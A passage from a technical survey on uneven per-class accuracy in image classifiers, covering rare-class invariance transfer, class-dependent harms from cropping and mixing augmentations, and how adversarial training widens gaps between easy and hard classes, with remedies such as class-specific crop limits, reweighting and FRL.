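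The more aeroplanes the networks had seen from every side, the better they recognised, in new orientations, aeroplanes they had seen from only some sides. The improvement was mainly for orientations that looked like a familiar view rotated within the image. Networks also did better on views close to a familiar one and on views with a similar outline, such as an aeroplane from behind after training on the front. They did poorly on most other views. The pattern held even when the fully seen objects were aeroplanes and the others were abstract shapes made of blocks.

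These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, whose rarest classes had five images instead of 4,000. They also suggest that in-plane rotation is easier to handle than a change of viewpoint, and that a rare object seen from a new side would remain a problem even with many pictures of it.

### Pretrained models

Pretraining on millions of photographs might supply the missing invariance. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, tested 11 pretrained models, including CLIP, which had learned from more than 400 million captioned images. They fine-tuned each model on rendered objects from 54 classes. In one experiment, all the training objects appeared in a standard setting. In another, half of the objects in 27 of the classes also varied in one respect, such as pose, while objects in the other 27 never did.

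The table gives the average accuracy gap in percentage points. The first column compares altered objects with objects in the standard setting. The second compares classes that varied in training with classes that didn't, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

| What changes | No class varied in training | Half of the classes varied |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 50.0 | 60.3 |
| Background | 22.1 | 46.2 |
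| Size | 20.2 | 47.9 |
| Position | 6.4 | 45.9 |
| Colour of the light | 3.2 | 49.7 |

Seeing some classes vary didn't help the others and appears to have harmed them. Only classes very similar to a varied one did better. The models plausibly learned a shortcut. If only half of the classes appear in coloured light, coloured light is evidence for one of those classes. That would explain why the lighting gap grew from 3 points to 50, although the pretrained models were hardly sensitive to lighting.

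Pretraining can still make accuracy more even across classes. ImageNet-LT is a version of ImageNet with between 5 and 1,280 training images per class. *GeNIe* (2023) reports that a network trained on it with ResLT, a method for long-tailed data, had 63.3% accuracy on the common classes and 40.3% on the rarest. CLIP, without training on this dataset, had 60.8% and 58.6%, though classes that are rare in ImageNet-LT may not have been rare in CLIP's training data. *SimLTD* (2024) found that detectors with stronger pretraining also did better on 337 rare classes, each appearing in at most ten training images. Both results concern accuracy, and a model can be accurate on ordinary photographs of a rare object without being invariant to its pose.

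### Learning the variation from all classes

The remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose is generative invariance transfer. It has two stages:

1. Train a generative model on the whole dataset to turn one image into varied versions of itself. The model doesn't receive the class labels, which encourages it to learn changes that apply to any class, such as darker lighting.
2. While training the classifier, replace some of the images from rare classes with versions from the generative model, keeping their labels.

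The test used German traffic signs in 43 classes, with between 5 and 1,907 training images per class. The generative model learned to vary the lighting, colours and background. The table gives mean per-class accuracy, and all the results use resampling. Focal loss puts more weight on examples the network classifies poorly, and LDAM trains the network to separate rare classes from the others by a wider margin.

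| Loss | Without generated images | With generated images for rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Focal | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| LDAM | 77.3% | 81.4% |

Part of the 10.7-point gain with the ordinary loss recovers accuracy lost to resampling, because the same network reached 68.9% without resampling. Limiting the method to rare classes, those with fewer than 25 images, was essential. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to every class, accuracy with the ordinary loss was only 66.2%. The generated images were poorer than real ones, and the common classes already had enough variety.

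On the characters, the method made invariance more even across class sizes. With the ordinary loss and resampling, it raised accuracy from 42.2% to 50.0% when the background varied, and from 39.5% to 49.2% when the stroke thickness varied. Augmentation with the true background changes reached only 44.2%, possibly because it did not add the natural differences in handwriting that the generative model had also learned.

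The method helped less on other datasets. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 (100 classes), it raised accuracy from 41.0% to 42.7% with the ordinary loss, but RandAugment, a standard set of hand-designed image changes, reached 45.5%. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species, the method did not help. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a stronger generative model may be needed to vary so many kinds of image without changing the species.

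Other methods add variation to rare classes inside the network instead of generating images. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) describes several that treat each class as a cloud of points in the network's internal features. A class with five images has only five points, so these methods use common classes to estimate how far its cloud should spread. One of them assumes that related classes vary in the same directions, which may hold for two kinds of van but probably not for a van and a bicycle.

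### Rotation and viewpoint

Zhou and colleagues didn't apply their remedy to rotation because they knew of no generative model of this type that had learned it. This hardly matters in practice for rotation within the image plane, because a developer who knows that such rotation is irrelevant can rotate the rare images directly.

A network may also be able to learn the rotation itself and apply it beyond the angles seen in training. Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, trained a network on digits turned by up to 72 degrees either way, in steps of 36. The network converts each image into 70 numbers, and a learned matrix imitates the effect of one step on those numbers. Applying the matrix five times imitates a turn of 180 degrees, which never occurred in training. For a new image, the program tries every number of steps and keeps the one that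 brings the image closest to stored examples in the standard pose. Accuracy stayed nearly level across the full circle, while an ordinary network's fell sharply beyond 72 degrees. All the digits had the same range of training angles, so the experiment doesn't test transfer between classes. It is also unclear how well the method would work on photographs or on rotations in depth.

Rare classes need new pictures to handle real changes of viewpoint. In *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes*, Beery, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on 13,553 wildlife photographs, of which 44 showed deer. Adding 100,000 rendered images of deer in varied poses and lighting reduced the error rate on deer at new camera locations by 39% and hardly affected other species. Repeating the 44 real images instead made the classifier worse than adding nothing, which agrees with the finding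 about resampling.

The best mixture, which combined renderings with cut-outs of the real deer pasted into empty scenes, reduced the error rate on deer by 54%, to 36%. With 1.4 million renderings, the error rate on deer fell by 88%, but the average error on other species rose by 13% because the classifier labelled too many animals as deer. Adding night-time scenes helped more than any other kind of variation, including viewpoint.

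More recent methods put rare objects into real driving scenes. *MultiEditor* (2025) inserted ten vans from a collection of scanned vehicles into street images, which added 1,192 samples to a class with 1,297 labelled vans. This improved van detection for both a camera-based and a lidar-based detector. *VERIA* (2026) generates matching camera and lidar data for rare categories and checks the content and geometry of each new object before using it. It improved detection of rare classes on two driving datasets.

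Zanjani, Abati and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Splatting is an Effective Data Generator for 3D Object Detection*, reconstructed street scenes in 3D and added objects at chosen positions and angles. Varying the objects' placement improved detection more than varying their appearance. Choosing placements that were difficult for the detector brought no further benefit, whereas Ruan and colleagues had gained a great deal from searching for difficult viewpoints when training classifiers.

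*OpenLongTail* (2026) generates whole views instead of single objects. It takes recordings of rare driving situations that lack some camera angles and generates the missing views around the car. These views have to show the same scene from different sides, so its tests on 218 clips from unfamiliar scenes also checked whether matching points in neighbouring views were geometrically consistent.

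## Image cropping in training that raises the average and lowers some classes

A class can have lower accuracy than others even when it has as many training images. In ImageNet, 896 of the 1,000 classes have exactly 1,300 training images each. Yet random resized cropping, the usual data augmentation for ImageNet, raises accuracy on most classes and lowers it on some.

### What the crop does

Each time training uses a photograph of height h and width w, the program takes four steps:

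1. Draw a share s of the photograph's area at random, between a lower limit and 100%.
2. Draw a ratio r of width to height between 3/4 and 4/3.
3. Cut out a rectangle of width √(shwr) and height √(shw/r) at a random position.
4. Resize the rectangle to the size the network expects, and keep the photograph's label.

The smallest crop allowed is usually 8% of the image's area. In a photograph 500 pixels wide and 400 high, a square crop of that size is 126 pixels wide (√(0.08 × 200,000)). After resizing, a dog in that crop looks about 3.5 times as large as it does in the whole photograph, and it can appear anywhere in the frame. Since the label stays "dog", the network learns to ignore position and size.

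Crops also hide parts of objects, which can improve generalisation. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) analyses a simplified setting in which each class has two distinguishing features. The network learns only one of them in ordinary training, but learns both when an augmentation sometimes removes a feature. A network that has learned to recognise cars by their windows as well as their wheels can still recognise a car whose wheels are hidden.

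How tight the crops should be depends on the length of training. Chou (2026), in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, trained 522 small vision transformers on ImageNet with different crop settings. The table gives average accuracy with PyTorch's cropping program.

| Training length | Lower limit 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 epochs | 67.1% | 67.4% | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| 90 epochs | 76.8% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
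| 300 epochs | 79.8% | 79.7% | 79.6% | 78.9% |

Chou also found that the lower limit on crop area doesn't determine the strength of the augmentation by itself. PyTorch picks the crop's area uniformly at random from the allowed range, but TensorFlow, another widely used library, picks the crop's height uniformly, which produces more small crops. With a lower limit of 5%, about 21% of PyTorch's crops and 36% of TensorFlow's cover less than a quarter of the photograph.

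### Losses of 22 points on single classes

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun measured how cropping affects each class. They lowered the smallest share of the image that a crop could keep in steps from 100%, which means no cropping, to 8%, and trained 20 ResNet-50 networks at each step. Average accuracy on ImageNet rose, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns.

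The losses carried over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues kept the ImageNet networks' weights fixed and trained a new last layer on iNaturalist's photographs of species. Accuracy on one species was 70% if the ImageNet training hadn't used cropping and 30% if it had. A developer who picks the pretrained network with the highest average accuracy on ImageNet could therefore get one that does poorly on the species they need to identify.

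They also tested whether cropping had raised ResNet-50's accuracy on each class, and could rule this out with 99% confidence for 26 of the 1,000 classes. Chance alone would produce at most about ten such results, so at least some of the losses are real. The count was zero for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, and seven for a small vision transformer, few enough to be due to chance.

Balestriero and colleagues suggested that some objects can still be identified from a tight crop but others can't. They ran six pretrained networks on ever smaller crops. For some classes, 8% of the picture was enough, while for others accuracy began to fall when the crop covered about half of the picture. Tight crops of the second group are in effect wrongly labelled training examples. Cropping can't explain all unevenness, though, because weight decay, which penalizes large weights and doesn't change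 the images, also lowered accuracy on some classes.

Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images from the classes that cropping had harmed, but accuracy on those classes fell as fast as before. They reasoned that these classes were only 1 to 5% of the total, so cropping all the others still shaped the network in nearly the same way.

### Cars that look like wheels

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found a more specific reason why cropping lowers accuracy on some classes. A tight crop of a car may show little except a wheel, but it keeps the label "car". The network then learns to predict "car" when it is shown a wheel, and accuracy on the class "wheel" drops. Correcting this drop therefore means changing the cropping setting for cars.

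A hypothetical example shows why exempting wheels makes things worse. Suppose training uses equal numbers of crops from photographs of cars and photographs of wheels, and some of the crops are close-ups of a wheel.

| Cropping | Close-ups per 100 wheel crops | Close-ups per 100 car crops | Share of close-ups with the label "wheel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight for both classes | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| None for wheels, tight for cars | 2 | 5 | 29% |
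| Tight for wheels, mild for cars | 20 | 1 | 95% |

If images in the wheel class are not cropped, the class supplies very few close-ups of wheels, so most of the remaining ones are labeled "car". When Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the 2022 remedy, average accuracy on the 50 hardest-hit classes fell from 53.9% to 43.0%.

### Labels that allow several right answers

Part of the reported loss in class accuracy came from how the predictions were scored. Each ImageNet photograph has one label, although nearly 20% of the validation photographs show objects from more than one class. Some pairs of classes also hardly differ, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". A network that switches from one name to the other loses accuracy on the first class without getting worse at recognising anything.

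Kirichenko and colleagues therefore rescored their networks with an existing set of reassessed labels. To make these labels, other researchers had vision models propose every plausible label for each validation photograph and had people check the proposals. For a photograph x and a network f, the two scoring rules are

original: correct if f(x) = the photograph's one label
reassessed: correct if f(x) is any of its accepted labels.

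Each class's loss is its best accuracy at any crop setting minus its accuracy at the 8% limit. The 50 classes that lost most under the original labels lost about 5 points on average, but only about 1 point under the reassessed labels. Reassessment also reduced the number of classes that lost more than 4 points from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. Barn spiders are the best-known example of a reported loss. Their accuracy fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels when the limit dropped from 70% to 8%, but under the reassessed labels it was highest with the tightest crops.

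The 1-point figure understates the remaining damage because it covers only the classes that looked worst under the old labels. Other classes look worst under the new labels, and 37 classes still lose more than 4 points. However, the measure slightly exaggerates losses because it compares the 8% limit with the best of ten settings, so random variation between training runs can make an unaffected class appear to lose a little.

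### The confusions that remain

Kirichenko and colleagues listed the networks' wrong answers that replaced the right ones as the crops got tighter. They left out animals, whose labels are less reliable. The last column gives the increase in the share of the first class's photographs that the network classified as the second.

| Relation between the classes | Share of confusions | Example | Photographs with both labels | Rise in confusion |
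|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar kinds of thing | 53% | Frying pan taken for a wok | 9% | 3.4 points |
| Things that often appear together | 21% | Academic gown taken for a mortarboard | 72% | 18.4 points |
| Two names for nearly the same thing | 16% | Sunglass taken for sunglasses | 87% | 13.0 points |
| Unrelated things | 10% | Bath towel taken for a pillow | 0% | 4.4 points |

Under the reassessed labels, most confusions between "sunglass" and "sunglasses" no longer count as errors. Answering "mortarboard" for a photograph of a gown is correct only if the photograph also shows a mortarboard. Cropping a graduation photograph can leave only one of the two in view, so the network may learn to answer "mortarboard" when it sees a gown, or the reverse, which is an error when the object it names is absent from the photograph.

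Under the reassessed labels, confusing a frying pan with a wok or a towel with a pillow still counts as an error unless the photograph shows both. Cropping makes such classes more alike by removing what distinguishes them. For example, tight crops of a towel and a pillow may both show plain fabric. Classes with fewer training images seem to be at greater risk, since 21% of the 104 classes with fewer than 1,300 images were among the hardest hit.

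### False positives and a crop setting for each class

Per-class accuracy counts a class's false negatives, which are photographs of the class that the network fails to recognise. It takes no account of false positives, which are photographs of other things that the network assigns to the class. Suppose a test has 50 photographs of cars and 50 of wheels, and tighter crops change the results as follows (the numbers are invented):

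| | Mild crops | Tight crops |
|---|---|---|
| Cars recognised | 42 of 50 (84%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Wheels recognised | 40 of 50 (80%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Wheels taken for cars | 5 | 11 |
| Share of "car" answers that are right | 89% | 80% |

Accuracy rose for cars and fell for wheels. The false positives show that these changes are connected and that the car class is the one to adjust. Per-class accuracy alone would suggest changing the cropping of wheels instead, as Balestriero and colleagues did.

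Kirichenko and colleagues turned this into a class-conditional policy, in which the crop limit depends on the class:

1. Train networks at ten crop limits between 8% and 99%, and count each class's false positives and false negatives at every limit.
2. Pick the classes whose false positives rise most when the limit drops to 8%.
3. Give each of these classes the limit at which its false positives and false negatives add up to the smallest number.
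4. Keep the 8% limit for all other classes, and train a new network from scratch.

Step 3 counts both kinds of error because the model still needs some cropping in training to recognise a class reliably. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy measured against the original labels.

| Cropping | All classes | 50 hardest-hit classes | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% limit for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
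| 60% limit for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| Hardest-hit classes exempt | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| New limits for 10 classes | 76.7% | 55.0% | 77.8% |
| New limits for 50 classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Setting new crop limits for 50 classes raised accuracy on the hardest-hit classes by 2.4 points (Kirichenko and colleagues report 2.5) and lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 points. Using milder crops for every class raised accuracy on those 50 classes by about twice as much but lowered overall accuracy by 2.1 points. Measured with the reassessed labels, the policy raised accuracy on the classes hardest hit under those labels from 70.7% to as much as 72.3%.

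The gain may be somewhat smaller on new photographs, because the same validation images were used to choose the limits and to measure the result. The policy also takes a lot of computation, since it requires training networks at many limits first. Fine-tuning an existing network with the new limits instead lowered accuracy on the hardest-hit classes to 53.4%. For routine checks, Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training one extra network with milder augmentation and comparing the two networks' false positives and false negatives.

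A small vision transformer had mostly the same problem classes as ResNet-50. Changing the cropping limits for only ten classes raised its accuracy on the hardest-hit classes from 52.3% to 55.5%. Transformers can therefore have this problem too, even though the newer designs in the 2022 test had almost no harmed classes.

### Cropping on smaller images

Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, looked for the same effect on small images, including Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when the crop removed 10% of the width and height, and was close to zero when it removed 43%. Accuracy on sandals was still rising with the 10% crop and peaked at 99.4% when the crop removed 36%.

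Besides removing detail, cropping probably lowers accuracy in some classes by making objects larger in training than in testing. Angelakis and Rass cropped every training image by the same amount, enlarged it again, and tested on whole images. When they removed 43% of the height and width, objects looked 1.75 times as large in training as in testing. Size mismatches of this kind lowered accuracy in the experiments on image scale. They report that a Swin transformer was more robust than two convolutional networks. Their reduced search, with coarser steps and four networks per setting, needed 112 networks instead of 1,860.

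### Mixing two images

Some augmentations combine two training images and their labels. Mixup blends the whole images, so a mixture of 70% dolphin and 30% lamp gets a label in the same proportions. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into the other, and PuzzleMix joins the most informative parts of both. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2023) compares networks trained with and without these methods. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Mixup raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 77.8% but lowered accuracy on 332 classes. CutMix raised the average to 78.5% but lowered accuracy on 225 classes.

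These counts overstate the harm because they include every class with any drop at all. Two sets of networks trained identically would also differ slightly on each class, and nearly half of the 1,000 classes would count as losing accuracy. The size of the losses is more informative. Classes that lost accuracy lost about 2 points on average with either method.

Lee and colleagues propose DropMix, which leaves a random share of the training images unmixed. On ImageNet, leaving 10% unmixed reduced the number of classes that lost accuracy from 332 to 316 for Mixup and from 225 to 187 for CutMix, and raised average accuracy by just under 0.2 points. The average loss in those classes hardly changed. DropMix helped much more with a small network on CIFAR-100, where CutMix had lowered accuracy on 21 classes by 7.4 points on average. Leaving half of the images unmixed reduced this to 12 classes and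 2.6 points.

### Training as a game between two players

Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, leave the crops alone and change how much each class counts in training. Their method, CLAM, treats training as a game. One player sets a weight wᵢ for each class i, and the other adjusts the network. If vᵢ is the network's accuracy on class i, the game is

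maximise over networks [ minimise over weights Σ wᵢvᵢ ].

After every epoch, the program multiplies each class's weight by e^(−τvᵢ), where vᵢ is the class's accuracy and τ sets how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. If two classes start with equal weights and have accuracies of 90% and 50%, then with τ = 1 their new weights are 0.40 and 0.60. No class's weight can fall below a set minimum. Without this limit, all the weight would go to the worst class, another class would then become the worst, and training would swing back and forth.

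The table compares CLAM with ordinary training, averaged over eight crop limits.

| Dataset | Worst 10% of classes, ordinary | Worst 10%, CLAM | All classes, ordinary | All classes, CLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.4% | 85.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.6% | 56.4% | 75.2% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet | 35.9% | 36.7% | 70.3% | 69.6% |

On ImageNet, the worst classes gained 0.8 points and the average fell by 0.7. This trade-off was worse than with class-conditional crops, although the two experiments measured different groups of classes. Jiang and colleagues suggest combining CLAM with more precise labels, such as the reassessed labels.

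They also argue that augmentation isn't the root cause of the unevenness, and their measurements support this. With ordinary training, cropping widened the gap between the best and worst classes by only 0.5 to 1 point on four datasets and narrowed it by 3 points on ImageNet. Cropping can therefore lower accuracy on particular classes while making accuracy more even overall.

### Less confident labels, and larger models

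Another approach changes the label along with the picture. Soft augmentation lowers the label's confidence as the crop gets tighter, so that a fragment of a car no longer counts as a certain car. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, extended this to other changes, including random erasing, which blanks out part of the image. One of their formulas sets the confidence to

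1 − φ²(1 − c),

where φ is the strength of the change, from 0 to 1, and c is the accuracy of random guessing. With 100 classes and half of the picture erased, the label's confidence is about 75%.

Softer labels improved accuracy with random erasing and allowed larger erased areas. They stopped helping when training used TrivialAugment, which picks one of 14 kinds of change for each image. In that setting, softening labels with the formula lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 80.2% to 79.7%, and accuracy on corrupted images from 62.6% to 60.0%. Siedel and colleagues recommend softer labels only when one or a few similar kinds of change dominate the training data. Their scores are averages over classes, so they don't show whether softer labels protect a class like "wheel".

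Tests on larger models have the same limitation. The method in *On-the-Fly Data Augmentation via Gradient-Guided and Sample-Aware Influence Estimation* (2025) adapts the augmentation to each training image instead of each class. It raised average ImageNet accuracy from 82.3% to 83.4% for ViT-Base, from 84.5% to 85.0% for ViT-Large and from 85.9% to 86.9% for ViT-Huge. The average could rise this much even if accuracy fell sharply on a few classes, as happened with cropping in 2022. Iglovikov (2026) notes in *AlbumentationsX* that users of a library that applies such changes automatically still have to decide whether a crop preserves the correct label for their task.

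## Adversarial training and the gap between easy and hard classes

Cropping explains only part of the unevenness between classes. Most ImageNet classes have the same number of training photographs, yet *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that ResNet-50's accuracy ranges from 100% on the best class to 16% on the worst. With 50 test photographs per class, 16% means eight correct answers, which is far too few for sampling error to explain.

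### Scattered classes and close neighbours

A class is hard partly because its embeddings (the network's internal descriptions of the images) are scattered. Zhu and colleagues found more scatter in hard classes than in easy ones. The weights of the network's last layer were about equally large for all classes, so a bias in that layer doesn't explain the gap.

A class's accuracy also depends on how closely it resembles other classes. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that cats and dogs had the lowest accuracy of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Networks usually mistook one class for another about as often as the reverse. On CIFAR-100, whose classes form 20 groups of five, a network often confused one kind of person with another but hardly ever took a person for a reptile. Different architectures had nearly the same weak classes, and changing the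 training settings made little difference, so Benz and colleagues think the cause lies in the images.

### Larger margins for scattered classes

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, MR², makes the network separate scattered classes from the others by a wider margin. If z_j is the network's score for class j and y is the correct class, the loss for one image is

ln[1 + Σ exp((z_j − z_y)/γ_y)], summed over all wrong classes j.

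With γ_y = 1 for every class, this is the ordinary classification loss. With a larger γ_y, the correct class needs a larger lead to reach the same loss. For example, if there is one wrong class and the correct class leads it by 2, the loss is 0.13 when γ_y is 1 and 0.31 when γ_y is 2. When γ_y is 2, the lead has to reach 4 to bring the loss down to 0.13.

The program sets γ_y in proportion to the cube root of m_y + v_y, where m_y is the squared length of the class's average embedding and v_y is the mean squared distance of its embeddings from that average. A second term in the loss penalises pairs of images from the same class whose embeddings are too far apart, which mostly affects the scattered classes.

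The table gives accuracy before and after adding MR². "Hardest third" means the third of the classes with the lowest accuracy.

| Network and dataset | All classes | Easiest third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 70.9% → 73.9% | 84.5% → 85.9% | 56.7% → 61.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.7% → 74.2% | 88.5% → 89.9% | 52.6% → 55.9% |
| Pretrained ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 80.4% → 82.0% | 94.5% → 94.8% | 62.7% → 66.1% |

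The hard classes gained most and the easy ones lost nothing, but most of the gap between them remained. It shrank from 27.8 points to 24.0 on CIFAR-100, and from 35.9 to 34.0 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The choice of margins mattered, because giving every class the same margin on CIFAR-100 left accuracy on the hardest third of classes at 56.5%. Two methods that put more weight on misclassified examples lowered accuracy on the hardest third by 0.5 and 3.0 points.

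### Cats and cars under adversarial training

Adversarial training against pixel noise greatly widens the gap between easy and hard classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its full range, or about 3%. Standard error is the share of unaltered images that the network gets wrong, and robust error is the share it gets wrong under attack.

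| Class | Standard error, ordinary training | Standard error, adversarial training | Robust error, ordinary training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 100% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 100% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 40.8% |

The attack fooled the ordinary network on every image. Adversarial training protected about 66% of car images but only 17% of cat images, and it made the network misclassify another 23% of unaltered cat images.

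Under ordinary training, the network already erred about six times as often on cats as on cars, though Xu and colleagues call the differences between classes negligible. Adversarial training roughly tripled the standard error on both classes. Because the error on cats was higher to start with, the gap widened from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, even though the ratio fell slightly.

Benz and colleagues found the same pattern with another residual network. Its accuracy on its weakest class was about 9 points below its average after ordinary training and about 30 points below after adversarial training.

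### The two-Gaussian argument

Adversarial training also lowers average accuracy, but Xu and colleagues argue that this doesn't by itself explain the wider gap. They use an artificial problem with two equally common classes, each a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points. The centres are at −η and +η in every coordinate. The second cloud's standard deviation is K times the first's, with K greater than 1, so the second class is wider and harder to classify.

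A single coordinate is enough to see what happens. Let the centres be −2 and +2, with a standard deviation of 1 for the narrow class and 2 for the wide one. The best boundary for unaltered examples is at −0.34, where the two curves are equally high. Now let an attacker move every example by up to one unit:

1. The attacker moves each example one unit towards the other class, so the centres are in effect at −1 and +1.
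2. At the old boundary, the narrow class's curve is now about twice as high as the wide class's.
3. Moving the boundary a little towards the wide class therefore saves about two narrow-class examples for every wide-class example it loses.
4. Training that minimises the average robust error keeps moving the boundary until the curves are equally high again, at +0.24.

| Error rate | Narrow class, no attack | Wide class, no attack | Narrow class, attacked | Wide class, attacked |
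|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at −0.34 (ordinary) | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Boundary at +0.24 (adversarial) | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

The average error under attack falls from 25.3% to 23.0%, but the wide class does worse with and without the attack. With more coordinates, the best classifier adds them, and the sum behaves the same way.

The proof assumes a linear classifier, clouds equally wide in every direction, and equally informative coordinates. The attacker's limit must also be smaller than η, or the attacker could make the two centres coincide. If both classes have the same spread (K = 1), the boundary stays halfway between them and neither class gains at the other's expense.

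In the model, adversarial training lowers the easy class's standard error, but on CIFAR-10 the error on cars rose from 1.8% to 6.1%.

### Why the easy classes lose accuracy too

In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) criticise Xu and colleagues' model for its specially chosen numbers. They instead analyse two Gaussian classes with any centres and any shape, as long as both have the same shape. They prove that if the classes are equally common, robustness generally lowers standard accuracy on both. The boundary changes direction as well as position, because the classifier has to stop using evidence that an attacker can reverse.

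In one example, each input has 4 strong clues that average +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and 48 weak clues that average +0.5 and −0.5. All have noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses every clue misclassifies about 0.003% of examples. An attacker who can change each clue by 0.75 can reverse the weak ones, so the robust classifier ignores them, and its error on unattacked examples rises to 2.3% for both classes. If one class is about seven times as common as the other, that error rises to 50% for the rare class.

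In Xu and colleagues' model, all coordinates are equally informative, so the direction of the boundary never changes and the easy class can only gain accuracy. In Hu and colleagues' model, the direction can change, but the classes have equal spread, so nothing favours either of two equally common classes. On CIFAR-10, every class in the table lost standard accuracy and the hard classes lost the most, a combination that neither proof covers.

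The distribution of the data also matters. Hu and colleagues show that when extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve, robustness can leave the gap between a common and a rare class unchanged or even narrow it. In their experiments with equal class sizes, adversarial training hardly changed the gap on MNIST but changed the gap between cats and dogs on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to cats being harder to learn.

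### Reweighting the classes

The simplest remedy gives more weight to errors on weak classes. In Benz and colleagues' version, every class starts with a weight of 1. After each epoch, the program adds 0.05 to the weight of each class whose accuracy is at or below the average and subtracts 0.05 from the others.

With adversarial training, this reduced the gap between average accuracy under attack and accuracy on cats, the weakest class, from more than 30 points to about 15. However, accuracy on cats rose by only about 7 points, while the average fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so more than half of the narrowing came from the other classes getting worse.

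Benz and colleagues also tested giving a fixed weight to a single class, as a developer might want to do for pedestrians. They chose cats, the hardest class, and used ordinary training. The last row can be calculated from the other two because the ten classes are the same size.

| Weight on cats | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on cats | 83.7% | 84.1% | 84.6% | 93.1% | 97.0% |
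| Accuracy on all classes | 92.9% | 90.8% | 89.1% | 80.2% | 60.9% |
| Accuracy on the other nine | 93.9% | 91.5% | 89.6% | 78.8% | 56.9% |

A weight of 20 cost the other classes more than 4 points each on average and gained less than one point for cats.

### Class-specific perturbation limits

Xu and colleagues' method, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), treats robust error as the sum of two parts. One is the standard error. The other is the boundary error, the share of images that the network gets right until the attacker changes them. Starting from an adversarially trained network, the program does the following:

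1. Measure both errors for each class on 300 images per class held back from training.
2. Find the classes whose error exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance, such as 5 points.
3. If the standard error is too high, increase its weight for that class.
4. If the boundary error is too high, increase its weight, or increase the perturbation limit ε for that class, or both.
5. Train with the new settings and repeat.

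Xu and colleagues used the larger limit because changing the weights alone didn't work well for boundary errors. When they raised the weight of the boundary error on deer, that error fell but the standard error on deer rose. Training on stronger attacks against deer lowered the boundary error without raising the standard error. They kept the limit at or below 16/255, twice the strength of the test attack, to protect accuracy on unaltered images.

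Using both weights and limits reduced the robust error of the worst class from 82.7% to 69.5%. The average robust error also fell, from 56.4% to 52.7%, while the average standard error rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. But whether average robustness improves depends on the baseline. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its altered copy, had a lower average robust error of 49.3% without any balancing.

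### Minimising the worst class's loss

Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, aim directly at the worst class. Their method solves

minimise over networks [ maximise over k of L_k ],

where L_k is the robust loss on class k, and k = 0 stands for the average over all classes. This is a game like the one in CLAM, the method for reducing the uneven effects of cropping. After each epoch, the program measures the losses on held-back images and gives class k a weight proportional to

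exp(η × the sum of L_k over all epochs so far).

If η is 0.1 and two classes have accumulated losses of 15 and 5, the first gets about 2.7 (e) times the weight of the second. A larger η shifts weight to the weak classes faster. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the worst class's accuracy under attack from 30.1% to 31.1% but lowered the average from 46.0% to 44.0%.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, point out that reweighting has a weakness because the class with the lowest robust accuracy on the training images may not be the lowest on the test images. They found that FRL made the two rankings agree less. Their own method penalises the spectral norm of a confusion matrix during training, without using class weights. The matrix records how often the network mistakes attacked images of class j for class i. The entries in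 column j add up to the error on class j, so the largest column total is the worst class's error. The spectral norm measures the matrix's overall size and limits how large any column total can be.

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with 18-layer networks under AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks. The two comparisons had slightly different baselines. CFA is another method that adapts the strength of the attack to each class.

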